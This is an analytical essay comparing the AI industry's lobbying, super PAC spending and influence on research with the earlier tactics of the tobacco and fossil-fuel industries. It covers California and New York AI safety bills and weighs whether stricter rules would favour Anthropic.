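### Who draws the comparison

Campaign Legal Center writes that the AI industry is following "Big Oil" and "Big Pharma", which spent lavishly on elections and lobbying for decades, and that its closest model is the cryptocurrency industry. It adds that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". That claim goes further than the evidence, because researchers still disagree about whether tobacco money changed many votes, and Leading the Future's donors don't yet have the federal law they wanted.

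In *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, a report for Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) groups AI with cryptocurrency and online betting as industries whose companies fund super PACs that put the industry's interests ahead of either party and use money to discipline lawmakers. Claypool counted $517 million in corporate gifts to super PACs for the 2026 elections by early that year, nearly triple the total for the 2022 midterms. Cryptocurrency companies gave $189 million of it, and technology and AI companies $60 million.

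Tobacco and oil companies appear in Claypool's figures only as donors to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that backs Trump. Energy Transfer Partners, a pipeline company, gave it $12.5 million, about twice as much as all the technology and AI companies combined. Reynolds American, a tobacco company, gave $3 million. Most of the technology and AI money went to Leading the Future, which is active in both parties' primaries.

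Academic comparisons are mostly about research. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared tobacco companies with large technology companies as funders of universities. They checked the published CVs of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of the 49 who had written about the ethics of AI, 32 had at some point taken money from a large technology company or worked for one, and one had not. The other 16 disclosed too little to tell, so the share with such ties is between 65 and 98 per cent. The count includes student fellowships and internships, which may have little effect on a professor's views years later.

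Abdalla and Abdalla call the analogy imperfect and do not claim that the companies intend to influence anyone. They are candid that they chose tobacco partly because readers have a "negative gut reaction" to it. This is a reason for caution, because readers can have that reaction without seeing any evidence about AI.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry facing regulation argues that there isn't enough evidence to act. They illustrate it with three unattributed passages and ask readers to guess which one is about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, another from a 1990 paper against climate action by the physicist Fred Singer, and the third from the letter that Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047.

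The passages sound alike, but an honest sceptic with little evidence would write much the same thing, so the resemblance can't show who is acting in bad faith. Casper and colleagues have a better point about disclosure. Seventeen researchers wrote an article calling for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI policies. Five had company ties that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. The group later added a note that several members had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations.

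The broadest comparison comes from Birhane and colleagues (2026), who searched 100 news articles for ways AI companies influence regulation. They found 249 instances of 27 "mechanisms", from lobbying to hyping technology, and wrote that many of these mechanisms mirror the strategies of tobacco, drug and oil companies. Some of that similarity comes from the method, because the team drew on earlier studies of those industries to make its list. The articles were published around international AI events between 2023 and early 2025, before Leading the Future existed. The team says it can't tell from its results whether any of the mechanisms changed a law.

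Others use the history more cautiously. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) predicts, but does not show, that technology companies will obscure harms as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the working group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047, includes case studies of both industries. It says explicitly that it is not suggesting AI companies share those industries' motives.

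### The three industries side by side

| | Tobacco | Fossil fuels | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Scientists and bills | Scientists, treaties, bills and a ballot measure | Bills, and the sponsor of one |
| Main channels | Paid consultants, front groups, PAC gifts, issue advertising | Trade associations, lobbying, a ballot committee | Lobbying, super PACs, non-profits |
| Example of amount | About $40 million against the McCain bill | About $31 million against Washington State's carbon fee | $79 million on congressional races in 2026, by both sides |
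| Unity | Mostly united until Philip Morris backed regulation | Divided over limits on carbon | Two rival networks |
| Internal documents | Millions, including invoices and plans | Some, including forecasts of warming | Few |
| Science at the time | Consensus by 1964 | Broad agreement on a human influence by 1995 | Wide disagreement about catastrophic risk |

The campaign against Alex Bores has no well-documented precedent in the tobacco or oil industry. Leading the Future named Bores as its target and gave his AI bill as the reason. The record contains no figure for tobacco money spent against Mike Synar and little sign of oil money spent against Bob Inglis. The only close parallel is in the cryptocurrency industry.

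Part of that difference comes from changes in the law, since super PACs did not exist before 2010. The motives also differed. Philip Morris hid its part in the attacks on Stanton Glantz, while Leading the Future wanted attention so that other lawmakers would hear its warning.

The AI industry's spending looks less exceptional when adjusted for inflation. In 1998, the tobacco companies spent $40 million in two months against one bill. That would be roughly $80 million in 2026 prices, about as much as all the AI super PACs spent on 68 congressional seats.

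Federal lobbying on AI has also not reached the level of past lobbying on climate bills. Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Climate lobbying peaked in 2009 and 2010, at an average of about $358 million a year. The two counts use different methods, and both include spending by supporters of regulation as well as opponents. The AI figure also covers work on any AI issue, most of which probably had nothing to do with safety bills.

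These totals leave out some money for state elections. According to Claypool, Meta was putting $65 million into state-level super PACs to oppose lawmakers who support AI regulation. If Meta spends all of it, the sum would be one of the largest in the dispute, though Meta also has other disagreements with state legislators.

### California in 2025

CalMatters offers the one direct comparison of amounts, for a single state and year. AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million to influence politics in California in 2025. Fossil-fuel companies spent almost as much:

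$34 million on lobbying + $5.3 million in campaign contributions = about $39.3 million

The figure for AI and cryptocurrency companies covers lobbying, contributions and behested payments to charities. The fossil-fuel figure leaves out behested payments, so it may be too low. It also combines a lobbying figure from Politico with a contributions figure from CalMatters.

The totals match, but the two groups used their money very differently. Meta and Google put about $30 million into two political committees. CalMatters also gives lobbying figures for six companies:

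Meta $4.6 million + Google $3.5 million + Andreessen Horowitz $0.3 million + Anthropic $0.2 million + Coinbase $0.2 million + OpenAI $0.16 million = about $9 million

Lobbying and contributions to political committees account for nearly all of the $39 million. Fossil-fuel companies spent almost four times as much on lobbying as these six technology companies, but the technology companies gave nearly six times as much to political committees.

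An oil company that lobbies on dozens of bills every year is defending an established position. Meta was saving money for future elections, which fits a threat better than persuasion. It could also afford to spend much more, since its California total of nearly $30 million equals about 80 minutes of its 2025 revenue.

### Money spent against researchers

A true parallel to the campaigns against Glantz and the climate scientist Ben Santer would be an AI company or its investors paying to discredit someone who studies the dangers of AI.

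The evidence for that is thin. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, which summarizes research by Birhane and colleagues, mentions retaliation against "whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers" but names no researcher and gives no sum of money. The study itself defines retaliation as action against whistleblowers or regulators, which doesn't include researchers. Another of its categories covers media campaigns against a topic or a decision as well as those against a specific person.

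*The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, alleges that a website publishing mostly machine-written news used a false name to request an interview with Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. The article connects the site to political consulting firms in Leading the Future's network. OpenAI later served Calvin with a subpoena.

If the account is right, the fake interview resembles the tobacco industry's use of front groups. But Calvin is a lawyer and advocate, so this was not an attack on anyone's research. The link through consultants also doesn't show that Leading the Future ordered the request. OpenAI, which is not a donor to the network, issued the subpoena, and a company may have ordinary legal reasons to do so.

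No one has therefore shown that AI industry money has funded attacks on researchers who study AI risk, though it may have. The public learned the extent of Philip Morris's role in the attacks on Glantz only after the company's files came out.

Companies can also influence research by choosing whom to fund. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that industry money distorts research even when nobody intends it to. If they are right, this applies to both sides of the dispute over AI safety bills, since Anthropic employs many people who study AI risk and Open Philanthropy has funded others.

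### What the companies knew and said

The most damaging tobacco documents showed that companies privately accepted evidence they disputed in public. Oil companies' files show something similar. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that a Stanford engineer told a task force of the American Petroleum Institute that climate change could halt world economic growth. Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger and promoted more use of fossil fuels.

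No comparable files have emerged from AI companies. Abdalla and Abdalla noted that litigation had opened the tobacco companies' records but not those of technology companies. They did cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. The documents are evidence that Google pressured its researchers, but they don't show that it hid a known danger.

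AI companies may also leave less written evidence for a court to find. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that businesses should not put dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. They argue that companies will avoid recording risks unless the law requires them to. This is one of the better arguments for safety bills that require written risk assessments, and it also means that a lack of incriminating memos would prove little.

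In public, however, the leading AI developers have done almost the opposite of 1950s cigarette companies, which did not tell customers about their cancer research. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The next month, Anthropic said it had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed.

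Kayser-Bril (2026) rejects the comparison for this reason in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He works for AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making. He argues that tobacco executives asked for more evidence of harms that were already happening, while AI executives talk about future catastrophes to distract lawmakers from current problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) accepts much of the tobacco comparison but sees the same limit. She mentions a cynical reading in which AI leaders stress the danger so that regulators will rely on them for guidance.

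Their explanation fits some of the events of 2023, when executives signed open letters about extinction and European politicians began to repeat the phrase, but it fits the fight over safety bills poorly. SB 1047 was about catastrophic harm, and Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future's largest known donor, has dismissed such risks as hypothetical, which is much closer to the tobacco companies' approach. If executives warned of catastrophe only to avoid regulation, the plan failed, because their warnings helped produce three state laws on catastrophic risk.

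Neither account fully explains OpenAI's position. Four months after the company published its warning about biological threats, its president, Greg Brockman, was backing a political network that opposed strict state bills on such dangers. The warning and the network's position were both public, so this isn't concealment. It suggests that a company can be honest about a risk while its leaders resist laws to control it. Brockman could reply that he wants a national law instead.

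### Scientists who opposed SB 1047

Supporters of the tobacco comparison also have to explain why respected scientists disliked SB 1047. Tobacco companies paid some of Glantz's critics, but nobody has shown that a company paid Fei-Fei Li or Andrew Ng to criticise the bill.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton are better examples of independence than Li and Yann LeCun, another opponent, who both have ties to the industry. Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to learn from. Their view is about AI risk in general rather than SB 1047, but it leads to similar caution about regulation. Casper and colleagues also found no undisclosed company ties for twelve of the seventeen researchers who asked for a high standard of evidence.

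AI safety bills had sincere critics, which makes the opposition to them different from the campaign against Glantz. The difference from the campaign against the McCain bill is smaller, because some public health advocates disliked that bill for their own reasons. An industry can spend money to amplify an argument that other people honestly believe. Li may have been sincere, and her criticism was still useful to companies with a financial interest in the outcome.

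The scientists' views therefore help in judging the bill, but they are little evidence of why donors spent money against it. Bad motives among the donors also would not make Jernite's objection about public research models wrong.

### Disagreement about the risk

Experts disagree much more about catastrophic AI risk than they did about smoking in 1964 or warming by the late 1990s. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* summarises an international scientific assessment by 96 experts. As of early 2025, they found clear evidence that AI was already causing harm through scams, biased decisions and invasions of privacy. They described the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as growing but unclear. Some thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

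Even then, the evidence was changing so quickly that a lawmaker who relied on the expert disagreement of 2024 would soon have been out of date. Newsom's working group published a draft report in March 2025, and in the final version in June it reported that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since the draft. One OpenAI model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test.

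Uncertainty also did not excuse the tobacco companies, because Judge Kessler found that they denied a link between smoking and disease that they had acknowledged in their own documents. The same standard would apply to an AI company that publicly dismissed a danger it had found in its own tests, but not to an investor who sincerely doubts the danger and spends money to say so.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on what a bill requires. Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern the procedures developers follow. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as requirements for risk assessments and incident reports, because these produce the missing evidence, which might never be gathered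 otherwise.

SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act contained both kinds of rule, since each would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Opponents could reasonably say that nobody yet knew how to measure that risk. That argument is much weaker against SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, which rely mainly on disclosure. Leading the Future accepted the amended RAISE Act, so its position on the law was less extreme than its campaign against Bores might suggest.

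Casper and colleagues too readily dismiss the cost of process rules as some extra paperwork. Yearly audits and legal reviews cost more than that, and disclosure rules can lead to stricter ones. On the last point, they reply that lawmakers would adopt stricter rules only if the new information persuaded them to. That is a good answer if lawmakers read the information carefully, but it is less reassuring to a company that expects them to react to headlines.

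*Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026), by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, notes that tobacco kills nearly two-thirds of its long-term users. It argues that people should compare how governments respond to powerful industries instead of ranking the harms. ASH was writing about social media, not AI, but if the same approach is applied to AI, the comparison with tobacco can be informative even if AI turns out to be far less dangerous than cigarettes.

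### Whether strict rules would favour Anthropic

Unlike tobacco and oil companies, AI companies that oppose safety bills face a rival network that campaigns for stricter rules and is funded largely by a competitor, Anthropic. That network, Public First, outspent Think Big in the Manhattan primary, although Anthropic had barred it from using Anthropic's donations in elections. Opponents of safety bills suspect that Anthropic wants rules that it can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't.

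A general economic theory underlies this suspicion. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The paper adds that the danger is greatest where technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources and regulators know less than the companies do. All three conditions hold for AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument against a central AI regulator, and notes that such influence need not involve corruption. An agency that depends on a few companies for technical knowledge may come to see problems their way.

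Suppose, for example, that complying with a safety law costs every company $5 million a year. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a developer that has just passed New York's $500 million revenue threshold, but only 0.01 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. The smaller company is at a disadvantage, but the expense is unlikely to keep it out of a business in which training a single model can cost far more than $5 million.

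The law exempts companies below the threshold from its main duties, so it would be a poor way for Anthropic to keep start-ups out. It does regulate Anthropic, along with companies such as Google and Meta, which can afford compliance at least as easily. The theory also fails to explain why Google, OpenAI and Meta, the established companies in 2024, opposed SB 1047, a bill that should have protected them if the theory were right.

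The objection is stronger for developers of open models. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against what others did with their models. That is harder for a competitor that publishes its model weights than for Anthropic, which does not. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act are much less restrictive, but a future law might restore that duty, which would give Anthropic a commercial advantage whether or not it sought one.

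New York's new office also deserves watching because it can write further rules. If it made Anthropic's existing safety practices the standard for everyone, competitors would have to rebuild their procedures to match a rival's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that AI companies would not be the only ones trying to influence a regulator. Lawyers, universities, health companies and other groups whose work AI threatens might also want rules that protect them from competition.

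Philip Morris's support for the 2009 tobacco law is the closest historical parallel to Anthropic's position. Either company could have mixed motives for supporting a law without that making the law bad. The comparison is still unflattering, because the law Philip Morris helped negotiate left cigarettes on sale. People who use the tobacco analogy against Leading the Future should be willing to ask whether Anthropic, too, prefers rules that leave its main product untouched.
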